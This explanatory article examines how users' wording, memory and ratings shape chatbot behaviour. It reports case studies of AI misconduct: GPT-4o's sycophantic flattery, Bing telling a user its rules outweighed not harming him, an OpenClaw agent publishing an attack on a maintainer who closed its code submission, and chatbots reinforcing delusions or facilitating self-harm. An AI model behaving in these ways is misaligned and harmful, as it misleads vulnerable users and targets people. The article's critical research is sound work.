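# Unintended behaviour in deployed language models shaped by their users

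## How a user can change what a language model does

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that produce text one small piece at a time. These models do not always behave as their developers specify. Unintended behaviour is behaviour that the developer neither specified nor wanted, whether or not it does harm. In a well-known early case, the tone of Microsoft's Bing chatbot changed during long conversations in 2023. People who talk with chatbots at length report many other cases, and some believe that the way they treat the model brings the behaviour out.

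Lyubomira Raeva, who works as a psychological counsellor and in quality assurance, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that a model's replies become more nuanced and reflective when she gives it calm, undemanding attention with no task in mind. She describes the shift as consistent and reproducible, but presents it as personal observation and does not claim that the model is conscious. She asks how one might design a study to measure the effect.

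Courtesy towards chatbots is common. Moore (2026), in *70% of Brits say please or thank you when speaking to AI*, reported that some people also apologise. A user's attitude, meaning how the user regards and treats a model, can affect the model only through words, voice, stored notes or ratings. The effect therefore depends on what the model does with these.

### How a model writes a reply

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its input, called the context, is all the text so far. The model uses the context to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again, until it picks a token that marks the end of the reply.

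Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the words "so long and thanks for". In their example the next word is "all" with probability 0.44 and "the" with probability 0.33. Once "all" has joined the context, the probability of "the" is 0.77. The probability of the continuation "all the" is then 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The same multiplication works for a reply of any length, and *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (2026) gives the general rule, which for a reply to a given context reads:

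$$p(y \mid c) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid c, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here c is the context, y is the whole reply, n is its number of tokens, and y_t is the token at position t. The vertical bar means "given". The left side is the probability of that exact reply given the context. The right side multiplies the probabilities of the reply's tokens, each given the context and the reply's earlier tokens.

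Every factor in the product contains c, so a change anywhere in the context, even a single "please", can alter the probability of every token in the reply. The formula alone does not determine whether that change is large or too small to notice. Each factor also contains the tokens already written, so a small difference in the opening words can substantially change the rest of the reply. Because the software draws tokens at random, the same context can produce different replies. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary. Values below 1 make likely tokens even more likely, while values above 1 make unlikely tokens more likely.

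The context includes more than what the user types. Developers or operators usually put a set of instructions, called a system prompt, before the conversation, and the user normally does not see it. The system prompt for Anthropic's Claude is thousands of tokens long, according to Jurafsky and Martin.

The probabilities come from the model's weights, the numbers in its neural network that training adjusts. In the first phase of training, developers have the network predict the next token across enormous amounts of text and correct it each time. The resulting model predicts text well but is a poor assistant. For example, Jurafsky and Martin describe an early GPT model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and responded with another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old.

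Post-training, the training after this first pass, turns the predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model on instructions paired with suitable responses, and then on human feedback. In the simplest form, the model writes two responses, a person picks the better one, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable. (Often another model picks instead.) The chosen response can still be false. In one published pair, about whether ketchup is a smoothie, the chosen response includes the false claim that Americans call all processed foods in bottles "smoothies".

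Post-training also gives the model a persona, the character it presents in its replies, which by default is a helpful assistant. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, treat the assistant as one of many characters a model can play after its initial training, and conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to it. If they are right, a user's words can move a model some way from its usual character without anyone intending it.

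### Four routes through the model, and one around it

Users can change what a model does most directly through the wording of their messages. In a Microsoft article, Kurtis Beavers, a design director for the company's chatbot Copilot, gives the usual explanation that models learn from human conversations, in which people tend to answer politeness with politeness and rudeness with some rudeness. This explanation is about the tone of the reply. The article also says that courtesy improves the model's performance, but it offers no evidence for this, and better performance does not follow from a more polite tone.

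A tone effect is a change in output caused by the politeness or emotion of a message whose task is unchanged, but in ordinary use the task usually changes along with the tone. Scott Valdez, chief executive of the company Ari, points out in TechRadar's *I stopped saying thanks to ChatGPT* that people who phrase a request politely often include more detail. Someone who writes "could you please help me with a letter to my landlord, I'm worried about the deposit" has given a purpose and a problem along with the "please". If the model writes a better letter, the improvement may come entirely from the mention of the deposit.

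A user can also influence a model through the conversation so far. Chat software normally feeds the user's earlier messages and the model's own replies back to the model. If one reply takes a solemn or intimate tone, it becomes part of the context and can make later replies more likely to take the same tone. A user's influence can therefore build up over an hour in a way that no single message would reveal. None of this alters the weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* notes that even telling a model during a chat that it did a good job leaves its weights unchanged. Jurafsky and Martin add that whatever a model picks up from a conversation is lost when the conversation ends.

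Stored memory consists of notes about a user that a product saves and adds to the context of later conversations. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists sources including past chats, saved memories, files, connected applications such as Gmail, and custom instructions, which are standing directions written by the user. Users don't have to ask for a note to be saved. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has also built up memory from past chats in the background, a process OpenAI calls dreaming.

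OpenAI's *Dreaming* compares ChatGPT's answers to the same question with and without memory. The user asks what to buy for automatic flash control in underwater photography. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general checklist, while with memory it names the user's camera, housing and flash units and recommends a particular trigger. OpenAI picked these examples to advertise the feature, and they concern facts rather than warmth. However, a note that a user enjoys long talks about machine consciousness enters the context in the same way as a note about their camera.

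A person who thinks their ChatGPT behaves differently from a friend's may be right, even though both use the same weights. Neither user can easily see why. OpenAI warns that the summary of a user's memory can omit details, and that the list of sources under a reply may not show everything that shaped it. A user who wants to rule out memory as the cause can open a temporary chat and select the unpersonalised option before the chat starts.

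Ratings are the only way users change the model itself. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure. During reinforcement learning, a part of post-training, the model writes responses to a prompt, and the training system scores them against several reward signals and updates the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. For an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April. Its early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user ratings had probably amplified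 the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

This route is slow and collective. One person's thumbs-up, together with those of many others, helps shape a later version of the model that all of them will use. So this route cannot explain why a model became warmer towards one user over one evening.

Finally, a user's expectations can change how they read the output without changing the output itself. Someone who expects a caring companion reads the same paragraph differently from someone who expects a machine. Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn found such an effect by describing the same AI to people in different ways (*Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, 2023).

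### Why "it behaves differently with me" is hard to interpret

A user who reports this may have observed a real response to context. Several other things would produce the same report.

When a model's behaviour changes, the developer may have changed the model. OpenAI did not announce its April 2025 update to GPT-4o in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. By then it had released five major updates to the model in about a year. It also tests candidate models on small groups of users, so two people can be talking to different versions on the same day. Someone who started treating ChatGPT kindly in the week of an update could easily think their kindness had changed its behaviour.

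Random variation between samples alone can create convincing anecdotes. Suppose a model adds a personal remark to 30% of its replies, whatever the user's tone, and someone sends it one curt message and one kind one. The chance that only the kind message gets a remark is 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%. About one person in five would therefore get a result suggesting that kindness prompts personal remarks, and just as many would get the opposite result, even though tone has no effect.

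Users who see a model become more forthcoming after they are nice to it are more likely to post about it on a forum than users who see no change. Because of this selective reporting, many consistent anecdotes can accumulate even where no effect exists.

Confirmation bias is the habit of seeking, noticing and remembering what fits a belief one already holds. A user who believes that calm attention deepens a chatbot's replies will look for depth after being calm and forget the flat answers. The questions the user asks in search of confirmation also go into the context, so the bias can change the model's output as well as how the user interprets it.

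A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *ChatGPT Just Suddenly Broke Free From Its Training*, shows how this may happen. The user had been pressing ChatGPT about its emotions and receiving stock denials. When the user tried what they saw as a more open approach, the replies became reflective, expressed gratitude and admitted uncertainty about the model's inner workings. The user had asked whether there was not "a subtle uncertainty" behind the denials, and ChatGPT repeated the phrase, replying that this "subtle uncertainty" had always been there. The user nevertheless concluded that training had suppressed competing signals in the model and that the right question had let them through.

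*So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, offers a general account of such episodes. Models are very good at inferring what kind of text they have been given from small clues in it, and post-training rewards them for replies that people like. Leading questions supply the clues, and the model continues the conversation that the user seems to want. On this account, the user did change the model's behaviour but is wrong about how. The changed context is enough to explain the new behaviour, without a hidden self breaking free. The essay concedes that nobody can yet read a model's internals well enough to be certain.

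In the comments on the essay, someone from the company AE Studio objected that whether such systems have experiences at all is an open question. The essayist agreed, but replied that a model's level of consciousness, whatever it may be, is probably the same when it announces an awakening as when it helps with geometry homework. It seems right to separate these questions, because one can leave open whether models have experiences and still doubt that a particular user's warmth caused them.

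Users often call these behaviours "emergent". Here the word means only that the developer did not plan the behaviour. Researchers who study how models improve with size use it for an ability that is absent in smaller models and appears rather suddenly in larger ones. A change of manner halfway through a chat involves no growth of that kind, since the model's weights stay the same throughout.

To separate the explanations, researchers need a comparison in which little else varies. They can use a frozen model, a version that does not change between tests, and collect many replies to each message. They can randomly assign friendly or neutral wording to each request, so that friendliness does not go together with easier topics or longer messages. They can also use blind raters, who do not know which wording produced each reply and so cannot favour the condition they believe in.

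Raeva's observations have neither safeguard, since she set the tone of the conversations and judged the replies herself. Her calm conversations also had no task. Lu and colleagues found that bounded tasks keep models in their default persona, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own processes tend to move them out of it. A brusque user who set no task might therefore have seen much the same shift.

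## Case reports of chatbots behaving in ways their makers did not intend

Most of what the public knows about unintended behaviour comes from individual cases, reported in transcripts that users post, journalists' accounts and sometimes developers' explanations. One authentic transcript is enough to show that a behaviour can occur. A developer that has the logs and knows what it changed in training can sometimes diagnose the cause. However, individual cases do not show how often a behaviour occurs, and they rarely establish why it occurs.

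### Bing Chat, February 2023

Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing in early February 2023, using technology from OpenAI. Within days users were posting conversations in which it argued with them or expressed strong emotion. In one that the programmer Simon Willison described on his blog, a user asked where the new Avatar film was showing. Bing replied that the film was not out yet and was due on 16 December 2022, then confirmed that the current date was 12 February 2023. After another user, Marvin von Hagen, published the chatbot's internal rules, Bing called him a potential threat and told him, "My rules are more important than not harming you."

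The best-known conversation took place on Valentine's Day. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, told The Ringer (2023) that it lasted about two hours and ran to about 10,000 words. The chatbot told him that its name was Sydney, described dark desires and declared its love for him. Roose had already seen screenshots of other users testing the chatbot's limits and, according to Fortune (2023), admitted trying to push it out of its comfort zone. Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, reported that Sydney had rattled users months before the launch, so journalists did not create the behaviour.

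In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing, Microsoft wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that did not fit its "designed tone". The company believed that very long sessions can confuse the model about which question it is answering, and that the model at times tries to reflect the tone of the user's questions, which can lead to "a style we didn't intend". Microsoft added that this style takes a lot of prompting to produce and that most users would not run into it.

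The explanation about tone is close to what many users believe about their own influence, and Microsoft could inspect the conversations. But it offered the explanation as a belief, after one week, and its post has no figures on how often the mirroring happened. Microsoft's account also fits some reports poorly. The false claim about the Avatar film came in reply to the user's second message, so a long session cannot explain it. The Ringer's interviewer described the romance in Roose's conversation as unilateral. If so, Bing was not simply returning his tone. In Roose's column *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, Microsoft's Kevin Scott suggested that the length and range of the chat may have contributed, but he did not know why Bing had declared its love.

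In a second post, *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft then capped chats at 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. The cap affected few people. About 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, and *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing* (Prakash, 2023) reported that 90% had fewer than 15. The company soon raised the daily limit to 60 turns, and *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (Neowin, 2023) reported a further increase to 100 on 24 February. A short session gives the model less text to confuse it and less of the user's tone to reflect, so even a cap that worked perfectly could not show which of Microsoft's two explanations was right.

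Outsiders had trouble checking the stories. Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, found that the same prompts never seemed to produce the same behaviour, and wondered whether Bing was learning or Microsoft was updating it. He reproduced the reported behaviour only when he followed up on von Hagen's post by asking Bing about von Hagen. Microsoft told Prakash that it had updated the service several times. Because the model was changing and its responses were randomly sampled, Thompson's failures did not show that the earlier transcripts were fake or exaggerated.

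### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Much more is known about the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, because OpenAI published two accounts of it. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, briefly explains that OpenAI had adjusted the model's default personality and given too much weight to short-term feedback, which made the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous". The second, dated 2 May, reports that besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

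The new reward signal from user ratings could weaken the main signal without anyone removing or altering the main one, because what matters is their relative weight. In the simplest version the total reward for a reply is a weighted average:

$$R = (1 - w)\, r_{\text{main}} + w\, r_{\text{thumbs}}$$

Here r_main is the reply's score on the main signal, r_thumbs is its predicted score with users, and w is the weight on user ratings. In an invented example, a frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 with users, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. With w at 0.2, the frank reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66. With w at 0.4, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68, and training starts to make flattery more probable. The order flips when w passes one third, although the frank reply still scores 0.2 higher on the main signal.

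Besides the change involving user ratings, the update included work on memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI saw some cases in which a user's stored memory made the sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory increases it broadly.

OpenAI's tests missed the problem for different reasons. Offline evaluations, in which developers run a model on prepared sets of questions before release, generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of everyone else. These users seemed to like the new model. But the measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn good ratings, so the result was weaker evidence that the model was ready than OpenAI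 took it to be.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although sycophancy was not an explicit part of their testing and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers rather than these impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April, two days after the release was complete, OpenAI could see that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which OpenAI says removed much of the negative impact. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The Sunday change shows that new instructions in the context can partly offset a tendency that training has put into the weights.

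This case provides better evidence of cause than Bing does. The sycophancy appeared after OpenAI updated the model and receded after it restored the old version. But the update changed several things at once, and the rollback reversed them together. The rollback is therefore much better evidence that the update caused the sycophancy than of how much user ratings contributed to it.

### The spiral personas of 2025

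In September 2025 Adele Lopez published *The Rise of Parasitic AI* on LessWrong. She had set out to study people who seemed to have become psychotic through using chatbots, and read by hand hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts on Reddit and a few other sites. She concluded that the psychosis cases were a small part of a larger pattern, in which many users described chatbot personas with strikingly similar interests. These personas encouraged users to spread the word and to "awaken" more of them. Lopez calls them spiral personas, after the symbol that recurs in their writing.

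Lopez arranges the cases by month. In April 2025 a user, sometimes with a long-dormant account, reports awakening ChatGPT. In May the user introduces the persona on Reddit with a long manifesto, and the two now form a "dyad", often a romantic one. A website or forum, a treatise on consciousness and recursion, or a campaign for AI rights follows in June. By July the AI writes almost everything the account posts, and users copy messages back and forth so their personas can converse. In August many users begin returning to their earlier interests, around the time OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, which it restored a few days later after protests. She says the timing varies a good deal between cases and that she chose the order partly for the narrative.

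Users also passed prompts to one another. A "seed" is a short text meant to bring out a persona of this kind in someone else's chatbot. A "spore" is a larger store of information about one persona, which lets a user restore it in a new chat or move it to another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and they produced the right sort of character about half the time. The test was small and informal, and she judged the results herself. Still, a stranger being able to call up the persona by pasting in a text counts against the view, common among these users, that it requires a long relationship with one particular person.

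The dates suggest that changes to ChatGPT also mattered. GPT-4o had been available since May 2024, but Lopez found almost nothing that fitted the pattern before January 2025, and then a sharp rise at the start of April. The vast majority of cases began with GPT-4o. The sycophantic update cannot have started the rise, because it came out more than three weeks later. Lopez suspects an update of 27 March instead. Users themselves credit ChatGPT's ability to draw on past chats, but that arrived on 10 April, which also looks slightly late. However, people were copying seeds, and a fashion that spreads by copying can grow suddenly without any change in the product.

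She also lists what seemed to make people susceptible, including heavy cannabis use, psychedelics, mental illness and an interest in mysticism. She had no comparison group, so these traits may be common among people who post at length about mystical chatbots without having affected how the chatbots behaved.

Lopez compares the persona's dependence on the user to an organism's dependence on a host, and she calls the relationship parasitism when it harms the user. She considers most of the personas parasitic, mainly because they reinforce false beliefs. Parasites don't need intentions, and she thinks it most likely that the pattern just happens to perpetuate itself. She also considers more sympathetic readings, in which the personas want friendship and continuity, and a more hostile one, in which they are preparing for a takeover.

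In a long comment under the post, a reader objects that the post describes the texts closely but barely describes the people. Users who believe they have met a sentient being in distress have an ordinary reason to help it, which the commenter would call misguided altruism. The commenter compares Lopez's approach to describing Christianity as a kind of text that copies itself through hosts, without mentioning that Christians believe it. The commenter also complains that the post accuses the personas of feeding delusions but doesn't specify which delusions.

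Lopez replied that she had left out individual beliefs partly to protect people from hostile attention. In her view, a relationship can be parasitic even if the person consents to it and means well, and many of these users were also acting on an inflated sense of importance that the AI had encouraged. Another commenter defended her approach, arguing that such claims spread in the same way whether they are true or false. The objector answered that nobody can predict which texts will spread without knowing why people choose to spread them.

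The objection is reasonable because Lopez worked mostly from public posts and found few transcripts, so she could rarely see what a user had asked for before the persona appeared. She mentions some personas that oppose spiralism and thinks they just mirror their users' opinions, but an unknown share of the others could be doing the same. Researchers who obtained the chat logs of 19 harmed users could examine the conversations directly. Some of the content may also come from the models, since conversations between two copies of Claude have turned spiritual with no user present.

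### An agent and its character file, February 2026

An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it carry out tasks, such as submitting code or publishing a web page. The owner of a personal agent can write down what the model is supposed to be before it does any work. OpenClaw is a popular program for running agents. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) explains that each OpenClaw agent has a file called SOUL.md that sets out its persona, tone and boundaries, and that agents can modify their own configuration.

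Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026 he closed a code submission from an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun because the project requires a human who understands the change to take responsibility for any new code. A post of about 1,100 words then appeared on the agent's website, accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom". Shambaugh described the episode on his blog, The Shamblog, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

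The agent's owner later came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. The Decoder reported that the owner claimed not to have initiated the attack or read it before publication. By this account, most of the owner's messages were a few words long, and the owner's only response to news of the criticism was "you should act more professional". Shambaugh's fourth post reproduces the SOUL.md file that the owner supplied. The file describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contains instructions to have strong opinions, not to let humans or AI intimidate it, and not to be an asshole. It contains none of the elaborate tricks people use to get round a model's safety training.

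The owner's grandiose description of the agent may have made it grandiose and aggrieved, but the evidence is incomplete, partly because it is unclear whether the agent acted alone. Commenters on *Malicious AI* (2026), a post on the security blog Schneier on Security, said that nobody can know this without seeing the prompts. 404 Media wrote of an "alleged" agent, noting that people had faked much of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents. In his third post, Shambaugh reported that the account had been active day and night for 59 hours and had published the attack 8 hours in, which suggests automation but does not rule out that someone instructed the agent to attack. He later estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the owner directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent.

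It is also unclear who wrote the file. OpenClaw's default version invites the agent to revise it, and the owner did not know when the lines about not standing down and about free speech were added or changed, so the agent may have written some of the most combative instructions. In that case, the file would reflect both the owner's attitude and the model's earlier output, much as a long chat does.

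A controlled study shows that an agent's SOUL.md file can change its behaviour. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions each. Five of the agents used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and differed only in SOUL.md. The agent with the default file averaged 92 words per post or comment, compared with 9 for an agent with a reserved oracle file and 261 for one with an explainer file. An agent with a contrarian file used 33 phrases of disagreement per 100 sentences, compared with 11 for the default.

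These differences are large, but they match the instructions in the files. The oracle's file included an instruction to speak rarely, and the prompt that started each session included a reminder to follow SOUL.md. Each file was used by only one agent, so chance events during the week could also explain some of the gap. The attack on Shambaugh differs because the published file contains no instruction to attack anyone. Testing whether the file made the attack more likely would require giving many copies of the agent the same rejection, half with the combative lines in their file and half without, and counting the attacks in each group.

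### One user, hundreds of conversations

Some users document what they see as an identity emerging in a model over hundreds of conversations, with dates, excerpts and a description of how its character develops. The same person writes the prompts, picks the excerpts and decides what counts as a sign of identity, while knowing what the record is meant to show. The record also lacks a comparison, such as conversations in which the user behaved differently or in which someone else used the same model. Its volume still makes it look stronger than a single screenshot.

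The conversations are not independent. If the product stores memories, notes from early conversations enter the context of later ones. Many users who want to preserve a persona also paste a description of it into each new chat, as Lopez's spore-writers do. The user has then supplied the name, tone and concerns that reappear. Five hundred such conversations may provide little more evidence of a lasting identity than the first.

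The other cases had some outside check. Users who did not know each other encountered Bing's behaviour, and OpenAI could compare two versions of its model. A self-study can still be useful if it preserves complete prompts and replies, since others can then try the prompts on the same model version without the stored memory.

### How many strange transcripts to expect by chance

Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 turns strange by chance, whatever the user does. The expected number of strange conversations is the number of conversations multiplied by that probability:

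$$1{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = 100$$

At a rate of one in 10,000, a million conversations will yield about 100 striking transcripts, all authentic. Users post those 100 and have no reason to post the other 999,900 conversations. OpenAI put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week in 2025. At one conversation each, the same rate would produce 50,000 such transcripts every week.

Real rates are hard to estimate from collected cases. Lopez roughly estimated that people started 15.8 billion chats with GPT-4o between 1 April and 7 August 2025. If she had found 1,000 genuine cases, that would be one for every 15.8 million chats. The true rate could be far higher, because she could find only people who posted in public, and one case can span many chats.

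Chance can also create an apparent cause. If 70% of conversations are polite and politeness has no effect, about 70 of the 100 strange transcripts will still come from polite users, which could make politeness look like the cause. To interpret that number, a reader needs to know how common politeness is in ordinary conversations. If only 40% of them were polite, the polite conversations would have turned strange at three and a half times the rate of the others (70 in 400,000 compared with 30 in 600,000). Even then, politeness might not be the cause, since polite users may talk about different things or talk for longer.

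A low overall rate can also hide a strong effect. About 1% of Bing conversations had 50 or more messages. If all the strange conversations were among them, a rate of one in 10,000 overall would mean one in 100 for long conversations. The 100 transcripts would look the same in either case, so telling the difference would require counting the long conversations that stayed ordinary.

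## What chat logs show, and what they cannot show

A chat log contains every message in a conversation, including those too dull for anyone to post online. With enough logs, researchers can count how often a behaviour occurs and see what came before it. But they have no control over what users write or why, so a pattern in the logs can have causes other than the user's influence on the model.

### Nineteen users who reported harm

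A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which a user and a chatbot strengthen each other's false belief. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied the logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots. The Stanford-led team found the participants through a survey, journalists and the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people emotionally harmed by AI. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The median conversation had 14 messages, and the longest had 5,067. Where the team could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o.

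After reading samples of the logs, the researchers defined 28 codes, each describing something a message might do, such as express romantic interest or imply that the chatbot is sentient. They then had a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, score from 0 to 10 how well a message matched each code, with the three previous messages as context. They usually counted a score of 7 or more as a match, but required at least 9 for the codes about harm and a few others.

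To check Gemini's work, the team took 20 messages for each code, ten that Gemini had flagged and ten at random. Three people judged each message without seeing Gemini's verdict. Gemini agreed with the majority on 436 of the 560 messages, or 77.9%. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, which a statistic called Cohen's kappa takes into account:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.779 - 0.489}{1 - 0.489} \approx 0.57$$

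Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each side had assigned its positive verdicts at random. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The human judges agreed with each other only slightly more, scoring 0.61 on a related measure.

Gemini's errors were mostly false alarms. It flagged 299 of the sampled messages, and the human majority rejected 116 of those flags. Gemini missed only 8 messages that the majority accepted. Its flags were much more reliable for some codes than for others. The majority accepted 11 of 12 flags for romantic interest from the chatbot and 13 of 14 for claims or hints of sentience, but only 4 of 13 for "grand significance", where the chatbot tells users that they or their ideas are of historic or cosmic importance.

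On average across participants, Gemini flagged 65% of chatbot messages for positive affirmation, 37.5% for grand significance and 21.2% for claiming or implying sentience. It labelled 15.5% of user messages and 29.4% of chatbot messages as endorsing a delusion. The paper gives the share of chatbot messages for all sycophancy codes combined as more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another. More than 45% of user and chatbot messages combined matched at least one code in the delusional group.

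The combined shares cover some fairly ordinary behaviour. The sycophancy group includes summarising what the user has said, and the delusional group includes talk of consciousness and awakening. False alarms also inflate some of the individual shares. If people would accept only 4 in 13 of the messages flagged for grand significance across the logs, the true share would be about 12% rather than 37.5%, though 13 messages are too few for a reliable correction.

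The way the team chose its participants limits the findings even more. These people came forward because they felt harmed, and the team excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions. The shares therefore do not measure how common such messages are among chatbot users in general. The study also had no comparison group, so it cannot show what set these users apart. All 19 expressed affection for the chatbot, but most people who talk to one for hours a day might do the same. One participant supplied 31% of the messages, so any result that pools them all depends heavily on that person.

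Asking for people who feel harmed can also miss people who were harmed but do not feel harmed. The Decoder reported on a separate Anthropic study of about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Anthropic wrote that the help was productive in the vast majority of cases. But users at first rated the harmful conversations positively.

The 19 logs provide better evidence that certain behaviours occur at all. Two researchers read all 81 messages that Gemini had flagged as expressing suicidal thoughts and confirmed 69. After these messages, according to Gemini's coding, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. The second figure may be too high, because people accepted only 3 of the 10 flags for facilitating self-harm in the validation sample. But those three cases are enough to show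 that the behaviour occurs.

### What followed a romantic message

The logs seem to support the idea that a chatbot returns a user's warmth. Moore and colleagues report that in the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to do the same and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience.

These figures must be odds ratios, as the caption to the team's chart describes them, because they are too large to be ratios of probabilities. The chatbot's romantic messages made up 45,086 of the 391,562 messages, or 11.5%. The team's formula for the chance of at least one in any three messages then gives:

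$$1 - (1 - 0.115)^3 \approx 0.31$$

The figure of 7.4 applies to the odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. Multiplying the odds by 7.4 raises the probability of a romantic reply from 31% to about 77%, making it about two and a half times as likely. For sentience, the same method gives a rise from about 34% to about 67%.

These differences are still large, but the baseline pools all 19 users, whose conversations varied widely. Five received fewer than five romantic messages from the chatbot, while others had long romantic or sexual role-plays.

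Suppose a quarter of all messages come from role-play chats, where 40% of messages are romantic ones from the chatbot, whatever the user has just written. The chatbot sends no romantic messages in the other chats. The pooled share is then 10%, so the formula gives a baseline of 27% for at least one romantic chatbot message in three. But all the users' romantic messages come from the role-play chats, where that probability is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. This looks much like the result from the real logs, even though no individual user message had any effect. Comparing a user's romantic messages with the same user's other messages would remove the differences between people, but the topic or mood could still change during a chat.

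Moore and colleagues also found that after a romantic message from either side, the rest of the conversation tended to be more than twice as long as after other messages at the same relative point. The researchers leave open whether romance keeps people talking or whether people who are already absorbed both talk for longer and turn to romance.

A follow-up study of the same users, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, estimated how much each side influenced the other. Their model predicts whether a message will endorse a delusion from which earlier messages did. Each delusional message raises the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) of later ones, and its influence fades:

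$$\text{influence after } t \text{ turns} = \beta e^{-\lambda t}$$

Here β is the initial strength of the influence, λ is the rate at which it fades, and turns are counted for the speaker being influenced. The user's influence on the chatbot had a β of 5.68 and a λ of 1.51, while the chatbot's influence on the user had a β of 1.25 and a λ of 0.86. The user's influence therefore starts more than four times as strong, but after three turns it is weaker than the chatbot's (0.06 compared with 0.09).

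The chatbot's influence on its own later messages lasted longest, taking about 2.5 turns to halve. It also contributed most over whole conversations, adding 1.09 to the log-odds on average, compared with 0.24 to 0.39 for each of the other three kinds. This is plausible because a model's earlier replies stay in its context.

The model fitted the data clearly worse when it left out the chatbot's influence on the user. The chatbot's messages therefore help predict the user's next message, even after accounting for the user's own earlier messages. Statisticians call this Granger causality, which is weaker than causation. Mehta and colleagues treat order in time as necessary but not sufficient evidence of cause.

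If a sleepless night makes a user more delusional for several hours and the chatbot echoes the user's beliefs, its replies will predict the user's next messages even if they don't affect them. The statistical model controls for the user's earlier messages, but only as yes-or-no labels, which leave out how strongly the user seemed to believe something. A reply may reflect that strength and so predict what the user will write next. The labels may also be correlated with each other, because the language model that assigned each one also read the three preceding messages.

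An experiment could settle the question by randomly varying how a chatbot replies to people in a spiral, but Mehta and colleagues rule this out as unethical. Replaying real users' histories to a model avoids this ethical problem, but it tests only how the model responds.

### Hostile users and poor answers

Other users are hostile towards chatbots. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) searched 777,453 English conversations for such behaviour. The conversations took place between April and August 2023 on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models, and on the demonstration site of a model called Vicuna. Users of such sites often test a model's limits, so the rates of hostility may not apply to everyday use.

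The researchers used two detectors. One was a list of text patterns for insults, threats, profanity, jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safety rules) and similar behaviour. The other was OpenAI's moderation software, which flags toxic content whether or not the user aims it at the model. At least one detector flagged 4.96% of user messages, but the corrected estimate of mistreatment aimed at the model is 0.90%.

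The gap between these figures comes partly from a narrower definition and partly from false alarms. For the corrected estimate, Zeng and colleagues used only the moderation flags for harassment and hate, leaving out those for sexual, violent and self-harm content. This reduced the share of flagged messages to 3.00%. They then had another model, Claude Opus 4.8, judge samples of the flagged messages. From its verdicts they estimated that 39.5% of the messages flagged only by the pattern list were real cases, as were 35.0% of those flagged by both detectors and 8.1% of those flagged only by the moderation software. Applying these rates to the number of messages in each group gives the corrected figure:

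$$\frac{0.395 \times 28{,}515 + 0.350 \times 3{,}240 + 0.081 \times 13{,}244}{1{,}498{,}473} \approx 0.0090$$

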